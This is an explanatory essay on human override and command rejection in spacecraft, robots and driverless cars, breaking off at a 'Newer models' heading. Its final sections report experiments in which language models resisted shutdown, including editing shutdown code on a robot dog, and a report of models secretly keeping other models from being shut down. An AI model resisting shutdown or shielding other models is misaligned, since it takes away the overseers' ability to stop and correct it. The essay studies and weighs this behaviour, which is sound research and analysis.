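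In May 2007, a sensor computer on ASTRO failed while the two craft were flying about 10 metres apart. ASTRO broke off and backed away without waiting for approval. The retreat protected both spacecraft, but the team took about a week to bring them together again, and controllers had to do much of the recovery. The episode suggests that a team can give a machine permission to retreat from the start, provided there is empty space to retreat into, but withhold permission to continue until the machine has a record of success.

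Robots inside and outside the space station have more than one possible operator. Astronauts can operate the station's large arm, Canadarm2, from a workstation on board, and controllers can operate it from Earth. Operating it from Earth saves the crew time, but the controllers depend on a radio link and camera views.

Astrobee, NASA's set of three free-flying robots, works inside the cabin, where either the crew or the ground can operate it. Each robot is a cube about 32 centimetres wide that moves slowly on jets of air from its fans, so an astronaut can override it by catching it, without a radio, decoder or working software. This works only because the designers kept the robots small and slow. An astronaut could not stop Canadarm2, which is about 17 metres long, by hand.

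### Nauka

The crew of seven had no such option on 29 July 2021. About three hours after Russia's Nauka laboratory module docked with the station, the module's thrusters began firing and turned the station. NASA first reported a rotation of 45 degrees, but later put the total at about 540 degrees, with a top speed of 0.56 degrees per second.

The station was out of its proper attitude for about 45 minutes. Controllers fired thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, and on a docked Progress ship to push against Nauka. NASA said the crew had not been in immediate danger. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, said the next day that a brief software failure had led Nauka to carry out a command to withdraw from the station. Withdrawing would have been a sensible response to trouble during the approach, but Nauka was already attached.

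Neither the station's crew nor NASA's controllers in Houston could command the thrusters to stop. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director who led the response, later explained that Nauka could take commands only directly from ground stations in Russia, and that the station would not pass over them for more than an hour. Until then, the crew and controllers could only oppose the module's thrust with other engines.

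NASA's standard for human-rated spacecraft requires, at a minimum, that the crewed spacecraft be able to command an approaching uncrewed vehicle to stop, continue or break away. But an approach ends at docking, and Nauka's thrusters began firing after that. Under the deep-space rules that Bayt sets out, the crew must be able to control the arriving vehicle until its guidance system is in a safe state and the joined vehicles can control their attitude together. That rule would have required the crew to have a way to command Nauka's thrusters, but it applies to missions beyond low Earth orbit, so it would not have bound the space station. It came into effect in this form in May 2024.

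### Jurisdiction and control in space law

The legal position in July 2021 matched the technical one. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. The space station's governing agreement applies the same principle to each part of the station. Russia therefore kept the legal right to control Nauka after it docked, even though the module was turning a station whose crew included American, Japanese and French astronauts.

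Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over a satellite it has registered, even when the satellite no longer responds to commands. Another state can't take over the satellite merely because it has become a hazard. This protects owners against interference, but operators of nearby satellites have to wait or ask permission to intervene. While Galaxy 15 was drifting, for example, the operators whose satellites it passed could only adjust their own operations.

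Most satellites belong to companies. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' space activities and requires states to authorize and continually supervise them. In practice, a company's controllers send the commands, and the state exercises its authority through the company's licence. A regulator can order an owner to switch off a transmitter, but it normally cannot send the command itself.

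The Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, require a working override on satellites. Each satellite must carry devices that can immediately stop its transmissions by command from the ground whenever the regulations require them to stop. The duty falls on the side of the satellite's own operator, and the rule gives a neighbour who suffers interference no right to send the command.

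### Machines and AI systems in European law

On the ground, EU Regulation 2023/1230 requires manufacturers to fit most machines with an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The regulation replaces an older machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Releasing the stop device must allow a restart but not trigger one. Anyone within reach can press the button, with no check on their authority.

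The regulation also requires that, on a machine with several control positions, using one position blocks the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. Two people therefore can't steer the machine in opposite directions, but either can stop it. This is similar to ESA's arrangement for the ATV.

Under the regulation, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do this only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras. If a machine's behaviour can change through learning, people must also be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

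Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar. These measures only have to be appropriate and proportionate, so the Act leaves more room for judgement than an emergency stop rule does. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

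Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### What requirements say about disagreement

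Written requirements for robots rarely mention override, at least in the documents one group examined. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers and sorted them into 21 types. Only 11 (3%) were about overriding or shutting down the robot. They then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from another 19 sources in six fields. Four concerned override or shutdown, one each from aerospace, healthcare, manufacturing and defence, and the other two fields, emergency response and social robots, had none.

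Mavridou and colleagues conclude that specifications have a gap at the edge of normal operation, where machines fail, restart or change hands. The counts support this only in part. A single clause can create a strong override, as NASA's does, so a low share of such requirements need not mean weak protection. The researchers also excluded requirements that did not concern teamwork, including those for robots that work alone, and may have left out some ordinary stop functions as a result. Still, they found only one requirement on recovering from a failure in the second set of 448, which seems too few.

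A report from MITRE, a US research organization, lets the operator override the automation and take partial or full manual control to reach the system's operational goals. NASA's human factors standard lets the operator change the robot's configuration, but only within the system's safety and performance limits. An industrial standard from ISO allows autonomous operation to resume after a detected failure only if someone deliberately restarts it from outside the space that people and robots share.

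These examples leave different decisions to the designer. MITRE's wording has no safety exception, so read literally, it would allow an override that NASA's clause for crews would block. NASA's wording includes limits but doesn't specify who sets them. Both refer to "the operator", as if there were only one.

The taxonomy has no type for conflicts between people who may both override the machine. The nearest types cover dividing responsibilities between human and robot and coordinating several agents. One example of the second has the system "make connections between requests from different agents", which would help it notice that two orders conflict but not decide which to follow. Mavridou and colleagues warn that uncertainty over who is ultimately in charge of a shared task contributes to accidents. Some of the five experts they interviewed also questioned whether the human should always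 control the robot. They described situations in which the robot might have to supersede a person for a while, which would make the robot another party to such conflicts.

Some rules for disagreement exist elsewhere. The space station's code of conduct, which the United States has adopted as a regulation, puts the commander on board under the direction of the flight director on the ground, but lets the commander act on their own authority in a contingency or on urgent safety work. This is much like the ATV's 20-metre line, except that the commander has to judge when the emergency has begun.

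The AI Act requires two people to agree in one special case, when a system identifies a person remotely from their face or other physical features. The user generally may not act on the match until both have separately confirmed it. Doing nothing if they disagree is a good default when the risk comes from acting, but it would be dangerous for a robot that has to act to become safe.

A third possibility is to refer the dispute to a higher authority. Bayt allows for this when NASA's authorities disagree about whether a design may go without a backup, and they have weeks to take the question to the next level of management. A crew and a flight director who disagree about an abort during launch may have a few seconds, too little time for a third person to hear both sides.

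Designers need to rank commands before the robot operates, and the ranking can depend on the command as well as the sender. For a robot arm in a hospital, a stop from a patient could outrank an order to continue from the surgeon's assistant, while a restart could require the surgeon. The robot would also have to authenticate whoever gives the command. Ranking is harder when stopping is itself dangerous. If the arm is holding a blood vessel closed, a rule that lets anybody stop it is safe only if stopping means holding still under power. The designers would have to exclude the emergency stop that cuts the power from this rule, or provide brakes that keep the grip.

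## Commands a machine may reject

A command from an authorized operator can still be wrong. The loss of the SOHO solar observatory in June 1998 is probably the best case on record for letting a machine reject a command. During an emergency, controllers with full authority over the spacecraft switched off a healthy sensor, and within an hour they had lost the spacecraft. The joint investigation board concluded that there were no anomalies on board and that errors on the ground caused the loss (NASA/ESA, 1998).

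### SOHO

SOHO watches the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. ESA owned it, and a NASA contractor operated it. Three gyroscopes measured its roll, the rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. Safe mode used Gyro A to control the roll, the fault detection electronics used Gyro B to detect excessive roll, and the main computer normally used Gyro C. After SOHO entered safe mode, the computer also relied on Gyro A for the first step of the recovery.

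The operations team had rewritten its command sequences to cut costs, lose less observing time and make the gyroscopes last longer. Two of the new sequences contained errors. One stopped Gyro A to reduce wear but left out the command that would let the software restart it in safe mode. The other left Gyro B on a high-gain setting, so it showed 20 times the true roll rate.

| Time (UT), 24–25 June | Event |
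|---|---|
| 23:16 | Gyro B's false reading triggers safe mode |
| 01:25 | Controllers begin the recovery, with Gyro B's setting soon corrected |
| 02:20 | The computer takes over roll control, using the stopped Gyro A |
| 02:34 | Thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft up |
| 02:35 | Gyro B, now correct, triggers safe mode again |
| 03:21 | Controllers begin a second recovery |
| 03:53 | Controllers switch off Gyro B |
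| 04:20 | The computer takes over again, still using Gyro A |
| 04:38 | SOHO enters safe mode a third time but cannot steady itself |
| 04:43 | Controllers lose the signal |

The thrusters fired because of a correction that only made sense for a working gyroscope. Each gyroscope drifts slightly, so the computer subtracts a known drift from its reading. Gyro A had stopped and read zero, so the subtraction indicated a tiny rotation that did not exist. At the rate in the board's timeline, this false rotation added up to about 0.14 degrees in 14 minutes, and the thrusters fired to cancel it. Firing them could not change the reading of a stopped gyroscope, so the computer kept correcting and the spacecraft turned faster and faster.

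After the second safe mode entry, controllers saw that Gyro A showed no roll while Gyro B showed a changing one. They quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty. The thruster firings and the Sun sensor both contradicted Gyro A, but nobody checked it against them. They also did not convene the formal review that standard procedure required before declaring a key component failed. With Gyro B off, nothing could detect the roll until the spacecraft had begun to wobble away from the Sun. In *SOHO's Recovery*, Vandenbussche puts the spin by then at about 7 degrees per second, far more than safe mode could control.

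The design allowed people at least 48 hours in safe mode to work out what had happened. The controllers began their first recovery after about two hours and their second after 46 minutes. They had taken a similar shortcut in March 1998, which also triggered safe mode but did no lasting harm, and the board thought this had given them false confidence. They would have prevented the loss if they had checked, at any time during the five-hour emergency, whether Gyro A was spinning.

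Ground stations detected SOHO's signal again on 3 August, and engineers then spent weeks charging its batteries and thawing its frozen fuel before they could point it at the Sun on 16 September. All its instruments were working again by 5 November.

A suitable rule would have been simply to reject any command to switch off Gyro B unless Gyro A was spinning. Software could have checked this instantly, rejected the command and reported that Gyro A was not spinning, which was the one fact the controllers needed. A rule that always put Gyro B's readings ahead of the controllers' judgment would have been worse, because Gyro B had raised a false alarm less than five hours before they switched it off. That false alarm may also be why they so readily believed Gyro B had failed.

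However, SOHO did not strictly need the ability to reject commands. Waiting two days would have been enough, and so would displaying Gyro A's state. The operators had also accidentally disabled one onboard protection, and they could have disabled a rejection rule the same way.

### Viking 1, Phobos 1 and Voyager 2

By 1982, six years after Viking 1 landed on Mars, its batteries were losing capacity. Controllers sent a new charging sequence on 19 November (NASA dates it to 11 November) and never heard from the lander again. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the team soon realized it had written the sequence over the memory that held the main antenna's pointing instructions. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so the error could cut both the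 uplink and the downlink.

The team checked each command before transmission. A ground station loaded the command, and analysts recalled it and verified its bit pattern. This could show that the station held exactly what the command's designers had written, but not that the command was harmless.

Engineers tried for four months to reach the lander. They first sent strong signals, hoping the antenna would pick one up from the side, and later sent 30 commands every 20 minutes. In April 1983, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that they would listen once more on 5 May, when a stored program was supposed to start a transmission without any command. The program was a precaution against losing the last receiver, but it also needed a correctly pointed antenna. Because the lander never replied, nobody could confirm the diagnosis.

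Controllers sent new software to the Soviet probe Phobos 1 on 29 August 1988, while it was on its way to Mars. According to The Space Review, a single wrong character in the upload switched off the probe's orientation control system, which engineers did only in ground tests, and the flight software had no safeguard against it. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeyev, whose institute was responsible for the probe, blamed the omission of one character.

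On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, so the spacecraft could no longer receive commands or return data. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) explains that Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointed at Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October. Rather than wait, controllers used a powerful ground antenna to "shout" a command across 19.9 billion kilometres. It took 37 hours to learn whether the command had worked, and they regained contact on 4 August.

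Voyager's scheduled reset is an alternative to rejecting commands. The spacecraft executes the command, but the effect lasts only until the reset, so the software does not need to determine whether the command was a mistake. The reset would have limited Voyager's silence to 86 days. A scheduled reset helps only if the machine survives until then. Phobos 1's batteries were draining, so it would have needed a reset very soon.

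### Grounds for rejection

A machine can reject a command because of how it arrived, who sent it, what action it specifies, its timing, or the consequences of carrying it out.

| Ground | Typical check | Can an authorized person force the command through? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Length, format and error-detecting codes | No, but they can send a correct copy |
| Unauthenticated | A code that only a holder of the key can compute | No, but they can send it again with a valid code |
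| Outside limits | Comparison with stored limits | Usually, by changing the limit |
| Wrong mode | Test of the machine's current state; inhibits | Usually, by changing the mode or removing the inhibits |
| Predicted to cause harm | Simulation, or a rule about consequences | Only if the designers provide a way |

**Malformed commands.** Executing a damaged command benefits nobody, because radio noise can change a few bits and turn it into a different command. NASA's core Flight System, a widely used set of flight software, checks the length of each command. It also counts accepted and rejected commands separately and reports both counts to the ground. Such checks may miss an error made before transmission. The faulty instructions for Phobos 1, for example, evidently had a form that its computer could execute.

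**Limits.** A limit can apply to a value, such as the length of an engine burn, or to a place in memory. A rule that kept battery instructions out of the antenna's memory might have saved Viking 1. Aircraft makers disagree about whether a pilot may exceed a limit. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the control. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier beyond a set angle, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further. The Airbus design protects better against a panicking pilot but leaves less room to respond to an emergency that its engineers did not foresee.

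The command that led to the loss of Phobos 1 was acceptable on a test bench but disastrous in flight, so the software needed to check whether the spacecraft was in flight before executing it. For the most dangerous actions, engineers add inhibits, which are hardware or software barriers that block an action until someone removes them. NASA's safety rules for Shuttle payloads required at least three independent inhibits where an unintended action could be catastrophic, such as a satellite's engine firing in the cargo bay. The engine would then stay off even if two inhibits failed. Controllers removed the inhibits once the satellite was far enough from the Shuttle.

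A two-step command works in a similar way. The first command arms the function, and nothing happens until a second one confirms it. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center recommends two stages for critical commands, with the operator acknowledging what the command implies. This protects well against accidental commands but poorly against an operator's false belief. SOHO's controllers were convinced that Gyro B had failed, so they would probably have confirmed the order to switch it off. A confirmation screen that also showed Gyro A was not spinning might have stopped them.

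**Predicted harm.** This reason for rejecting a command covers the most errors but is the hardest to apply, because the machine or a ground computer has to predict what the command will do. A simulator had indicated problems with SOHO's plan for the week, but the operators started the plan while still comparing the results with those of a second simulator. Nobody had kept the first simulator up to date with the spacecraft's software. During the emergency, an engineer who might have found the real fault spent time on the discrepancies, which concerned a later manoeuvre.

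A command that looks self-destructive may be what the operators want. According to Mudgway, controllers ordered the Viking 1 orbiter to turn off its transmitters permanently in August 1980 because it was about to go out of control and international agreements did not allow it to keep transmitting. In 2017, NASA steered Cassini into Saturn's atmosphere to keep it from ever contaminating the planet's moons. A firm rule against commands that end the mission would have blocked both actions. Operators therefore need a way to insist on a command after a warning, even when the prediction of harm is correct.

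### The cost of a mistaken refusal

A check that catches harmful commands will also reject some good ones. Suppose a hypothetical mission sends 10,000 commands, five of them harmful, and an onboard check rejects four of the five along with 0.5% of the rest, or about 50 good commands. At SOHO's distance, a signal takes about ten seconds to get there and back, so each mistaken rejection delays a command only by the minutes controllers need to read the reason and send the command again. At Voyager 2's distance, each delay is at least 37 hours, and 50 of them add up to at least 77 days.

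For a distant spacecraft, it therefore makes sense to run most checks on the ground before transmission, when a mistaken refusal does little harm. But only an onboard check can use the spacecraft's state at the moment the command takes effect. A command may be safe when it leaves Earth and harmful 18 hours later because a unit has failed since. Checks that depend on the current state, like the rule about SOHO's gyroscopes, belong on board, while checks that compare a command with the mission's plans or memory layout can stay on the ground.

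During a critical event, any delay may be unacceptable. A spacecraft that rejects part of its orbit insertion sequence can fail to enter orbit, just like one that goes into safe mode. Engineers can avoid a rejection during the event by having the spacecraft check the whole sequence on receipt, days earlier, while controllers can still correct it.

### Operator error and sabotage

JPL's 1995 practice, published by NASA, left protection against operator error and sabotage optional to keep the software simple. According to the practice, data integrity checks and some software checks already gave spacecraft a little protection.

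The rule was sensible because software can detect an overheating unit by comparing its temperature with a threshold, but has no similar way to measure a mistake. Switching off a gyroscope, for example, is correct only if it has failed. To recognize an error, the software would need to know what the operators intended or work out the consequences, and each new rule would bring bugs and false alarms. JPL also had experienced teams who reviewed commands before sending them. SOHO showed the danger of weak review. The person who changed the faulty gyroscope procedure did not know the system well enough, and the change had no adequate independent review.

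NASA has since changed its position on sabotage much more than on mistakes. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022), first issued in 2019, requires programmes to protect commands from the operations centre through to execution on the spacecraft, using encryption that meets a federal standard. It cites incidents on the command links of civil missions, and experiments on spacecraft at the end of their missions which found that spacecraft without encryption or authentication were particularly susceptible. Operators must also report unexplained interference and train to do so. The standard binds JPL only as far as JPL's contracts specify.

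Protection against honest mistakes has developed less systematically. Goddard bans any single command that turns a spacecraft off, and crewed spacecraft are required to survive an inadvertent action by an operator. In a bulletin, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center advises missions to validate commands and adjustable data before each use, but does not require it. A robotic mission can still carry out a harmful command from its own control room while fully meeting NASA's security standard.

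### Authentication

Authentication checks that a command comes from someone who holds the right key. The sender's equipment uses the key to compute a short code from the command, and the spacecraft repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. Encryption separately hides the command's content. *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication* (Sank, June 2026) sets out a method for NASA's Goddard centre that combines the two and lengthens the code from 64 to 128 bits. A random 128-bit code would have about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being correct.

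However strong it is, the code shows only who sent the command. The order to switch off SOHO's Gyro B would have passed.

A fault can also make a spacecraft reject its owner's commands. The ground and the spacecraft need matching keys, and many systems also number their messages, so the counts at both ends must match too. If a power failure erases the key or the count from the spacecraft's memory, the owner's commands will fail the test as a stranger's would. The command loss timer could then start its search for a working radio, but switching antennas won't restore a lost key. Engineers also have to ensure that only accepted commands reset the timer, because a stream of rejected ones could otherwise keep the search from starting.

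NASA's standard allows a backup command link without encryption, but if the main link is encrypted, the backup must at least use authentication. The rationale is that missions have to balance command authority against the ability to recover from an anomaly, and that emergency modes need protection too. On missions with an encrypted main link, the spacecraft therefore can't accept commands from just anybody after a long silence. Operators need another way to regain control, such as a reserve key in memory that survives a loss of power. Engineers can test this by cutting and restoring power to a copy of the spacecraft on the ground, then sending it a command.

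Hardware commands, like those that reached Spirit, bypass the flight software, so an authentication check that runs only in that software would not cover them. They need a separate check that still works after the software fails.

The standard is more flexible for deep space, which it defines as more than 2 million kilometres from Earth. A mission there may limit encryption or authentication on the radio link if the threat is low and they would seriously burden operations or endanger the mission's success. SOHO, at 1.5 million kilometres, would not qualify. The exception is reasonable because few people can transmit to a distant probe, and a probe that wrongly rejects its owner's commands can be lost permanently.

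Operators also need to know why a command failed. In the method Sank describes, the spacecraft first corrects transmission errors and then checks authentication, and operators can see from its data which step failed. They need to resend a damaged command, but a failed authentication code may mean an attempted intrusion. However, a transmission error that the first step misses can look like a security failure in the second.

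### Robots that decline instructions

All these checks use fixed rules. Some roboticists want robots to consider a much wider range of reasons for rejecting a command, mainly because people who don't know the robots' limits will give them spoken instructions.

"Sorry, I Can't Do That" (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) proposes that a robot check five kinds of condition before accepting an instruction: that it knows how to do the task, that it is physically able to, that it can do it now given its other goals, that the person's role obliges it to comply, and that the action would not break a norm, such as a rule against causing harm. If any condition fails, the robot declines and gives the reason, so the person can correct a misunderstanding.

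In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a table, and a person tells it to walk forward past the edge. It declines because there is no support ahead. When the person promises to catch it, it walks forward, and the person catches it. In another demonstration, the robot declines to switch off its obstacle detection because the speaker has no authority to order this. These two grounds for refusal, consequences and authority, correspond to predicted harm and authentication on a spacecraft.

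The demonstrations show that a robot can state a refusal and withdraw it when given new information, but not that it can judge that information. The robot at the table's edge accepted a promise it couldn't check, and a careless or malicious person could make the same promise. But if the robot refused to believe anyone, people could no longer correct its mistakes.

Mirsky takes guide dogs as her model. A guide dog normally obeys its handler but refuses an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. She and Peter Stone proposed a robot guide with the same ability in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (2021). In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), she argues that most cooperative AI systems obey too rigidly and that designers should give them some room to disobey, within boundaries that researchers still need to work out.

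A guide dog's refusal is acceptable for reasons that may not apply to a robot. The dog can see a car that the handler cannot. It refuses by standing still at the kerb, which is nearly always safe, and the handler can wait, listen and give the order again. SOHO's case meets only some of these conditions, because the controllers could have seen the state of Gyro A if they had looked. If a robot is supporting a patient's weight, refusing to move may hurt the patient as much as moving would.

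One objection to giving robots wider discretion is that they would refuse commands because of faulty sensors, much as DART's software manoeuvred using a wrong speed. Another is that a robot might have the wrong values. A firefighter might send a robot into a burning room knowing that it will be destroyed, and a robot that weighs its own survival too heavily would refuse this good order. Responsibility also becomes less clear. If somebody is hurt because a robot declines an instruction, the operator can blame the manufacturer, which can in turn blame the operator's ambiguous wording.

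A refusal can also influence the person giving the order. In an earlier experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, people told a robot to knock down towers of cans, one of which it appeared to have just built. When the robot protested and acted distressed, some of them left that tower standing, although nothing practical had changed. A robot that declines an order should therefore state a fact that people can check, such as "no floor ahead", and show no distress. Otherwise people may hesitate to use an override that still works.

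These objections are weaker when the robot pauses and asks for confirmation instead of refusing outright. If there is time for an answer, asking provides most of the benefit of intelligent disobedience. A firm refusal is justified only when the machine has information the person lacks, cannot explain it in time, and can safely do nothing.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo's driverless cars can decline guidance from the company's staff. When a car meets a confusing scene, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a remote worker. Waymo (2024) states in *Fleet Response* that the worker can answer questions, point out closed lanes, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The driving software evaluates this input and remains in control of the car.

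Waymo describes the guidance its remote workers give its cars as advice, not commands, so a car that ignores it is not disobeying. This arrangement suits the different abilities of the worker and the software. The worker is better at interpreting a hand-painted sign, but sees the scene through cameras and a data link, so a cyclist may appear after the worker makes a suggestion but before the car moves. The software can react to the cyclist at once.

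A driverless car that is allowed to reject bad guidance may still follow it. In January 2024, a Waymo car entered an intersection against a red light after a remote worker gave it mistaken guidance. The software could in principle have rejected the guidance, since driverless cars normally detect red lights themselves.

Passengers can control the car more directly by pressing a button to make it pull over. The car then looks for a suitable place to stop, so it doesn't have to refuse the command or obey it dangerously. SOHO could similarly have accepted the command to leave safe mode but waited to carry it out until Gyro A was spinning.

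### Telling rejection from resistance

A refusal counts here as rejecting a command if the operators set the rule behind it, the machine reported it, and the operators can override it. When all three conditions hold, people remain in control. The table applies these conditions to several cases.

| Case | Did the operators set the rule? | Is the refusal reported? | Can they override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
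| A spacecraft discards a damaged command | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sending a correct copy |
| A spacecraft refuses to switch off its last working gyroscope | Yes | Yes | Yes, by disabling the rule |
| A spacecraft that has lost its key refuses its owner | Yes | Perhaps | Only through a backup link |
| A robot refuses to walk off a table | Yes | Yes, aloud | Yes, with a reason that it accepts |
| A robot edits the program that would shut it down | No | No | Perhaps not |

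Only the last case is resistance, because the robot acts to keep an order from taking effect. The spacecraft without a key cannot accept commands because of a fault. Its owner is just as unable to command it, so a poor score on these questions shows that something needs fixing but not what caused the problem.

The robot at the table's edge passes only as long as it accepts the reason it is given. If people can override a refusal only by persuading the machine, the machine makes the final decision. An operator therefore needs a command that works without persuasion, as an astronaut has under NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft. A machine must not apply a rejection rule to the command that removes that rule, or it could reject the command and keep the rule. The override also has to work in time. Voyager 2's operators can remove a bad rule, but because of the distance they need at least 37 hours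 to learn of a refusal and get a correction to the spacecraft.

When engineers write a rule in code, it is easy to establish who set it. This is much harder when a language model makes the robot's decisions, because the model may decline an order based on something it learned in training that no operator chose or can find. Even a polite explanation from the model doesn't establish who set the rule. The problem matters most when the order is to shut down, a case researchers have begun to test in experiments.

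## Shutdown resistance in robots run by language models

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a February 2026 report from the independent AI safety group Palisade Research, describes how a language model controlling a robot dog behaved when a person tried to switch the robot off. The researchers had the model patrol a room, using images from the robot's camera and replying with movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

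The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot, after the camera showed someone pressing the button, and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Its methods included changing the code that handled shutdown. In simulation, explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made this behavior less frequent but did not eliminate it. The behavior counts as resistance rather than rejection because the operators had set no rule that let the robot decline.

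Ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often the physical robot resists shutdown. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the physical robot and from about 42% to 62% for the simulation, so the two rates could be the same. The experiment shows that a model can resist shutdown on real hardware, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Palisade also staged the scenario, in which the robot had no fault and the person had no pressing reason to stop it.

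### The larger study in software

Palisade's researchers had already tested the same behaviour in software, on a much larger scale. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command after each one to get the next. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut down the computer. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and went on to further problems.

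Resistance to shutdown varied widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions did not tell them to allow shutdown. In Palisade's first tests, in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models never resisted.

Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in most trials. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with those in News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

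| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials with resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interrupts the task | 67% |
| Allow shutdown, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The strangest result is in the last row. Schlatter and colleagues found that moving the instruction to the system prompt consistently made the models less obedient. A system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which AI companies generally train models to rank above a user's messages, so the move should have made the models more obedient.

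This sensitivity is a problem for engineers even if some wording works perfectly. In these trials, Grok 4 allowed the shutdown 98% or 3% of the time, depending on how the instruction was phrased and where it appeared. A robot's operators would have to find the right wording by testing, and they might have to test again each time they changed the model or the task.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

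Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed a more ordinary explanation. The user had told the model to finish the problems, a later message announced a shutdown that would prevent this, and it was unclear which mattered more.

Researchers rebuilt Palisade's environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The model complied in 7% of runs without an instruction to allow shutdown and in 84% with one. Many of the noncompliant runs without the instruction were fairly harmless, as the model often tried to save its results or submit its answers early.

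The researchers then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep asking for problems. They added the second instruction because the model sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently thinking this was how to comply. Compliance rose to 100%. Because they added both instructions at once, the result doesn't show how much of the earlier failure came from unclear priorities and how much from not knowing how to comply.

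Two further tests addressed self-preservation more directly. In one, the researchers kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In the other, they used the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each test, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each.

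Palisade had also tried clearer prompts of its own, but some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. The two teams' results therefore mostly agree, and the prompts' wording explains much of the difference between them.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent replication by a participant in a one-week project. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's code and prompt, compared with the 23% Palisade reported. It resisted in none of 100 runs with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. That result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the participant tested only one model. But it shows that the clearer wording reduced resistance in Palisade's own environment, under Palisade's definition of resistance.

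### What each explanation predicts

Results are mixed on whether ambiguous instructions or a drive to survive causes the resistance. If ambiguous instructions cause it, it should disappear when the priorities are clear or the task is over, and a threat to the model's existence should make no difference. If a drive to survive causes it, it should generally persist in those cases and increase when the model's existence is threatened.

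| Result | Ambiguous instructions | Drive to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Models allow shutdown once their task is finished | Fits | Does not fit |
| Models with clear instructions allow shutdown even when told they will be wiped | Fits | Does not fit |
| Models resist more when told that they will never run again | Does not fit | Fits |
| Models resist more when the instruction is in the system prompt | Does not fit | Does not fit |

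The third result comes from an early Palisade test that included a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model. It seems to contradict the second result, but Palisade's prompt left the priorities less clear than Google DeepMind's did, and the threat may matter only when the instructions are ambiguous. Palisade's researchers also thought the models probably recognized the warning as fiction because it was so unrealistic.

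Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that researchers found models secretly acting to keep other models from being shut down. This result may also fit neither explanation. Protecting another model would not help the acting model survive, and ambiguity could explain the behavior only if the acting model's own instructions gave it some reason to keep the other one running.

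A third explanation, between these two, came from a reader of Google DeepMind's post, who argued that a model may recognize that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and avoid shutdown for that reason unless a clear instruction outweighs it. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the current task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency to self-preservation. The two largely agreed on this point but disagreed about whether such reasoning is evidence of a broader danger, which these experiments cannot settle.

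This third explanation seems the most plausible to me of the three for Grok 4's 67%, since that instruction explicitly covered an unfinished task.

 

### Newer models

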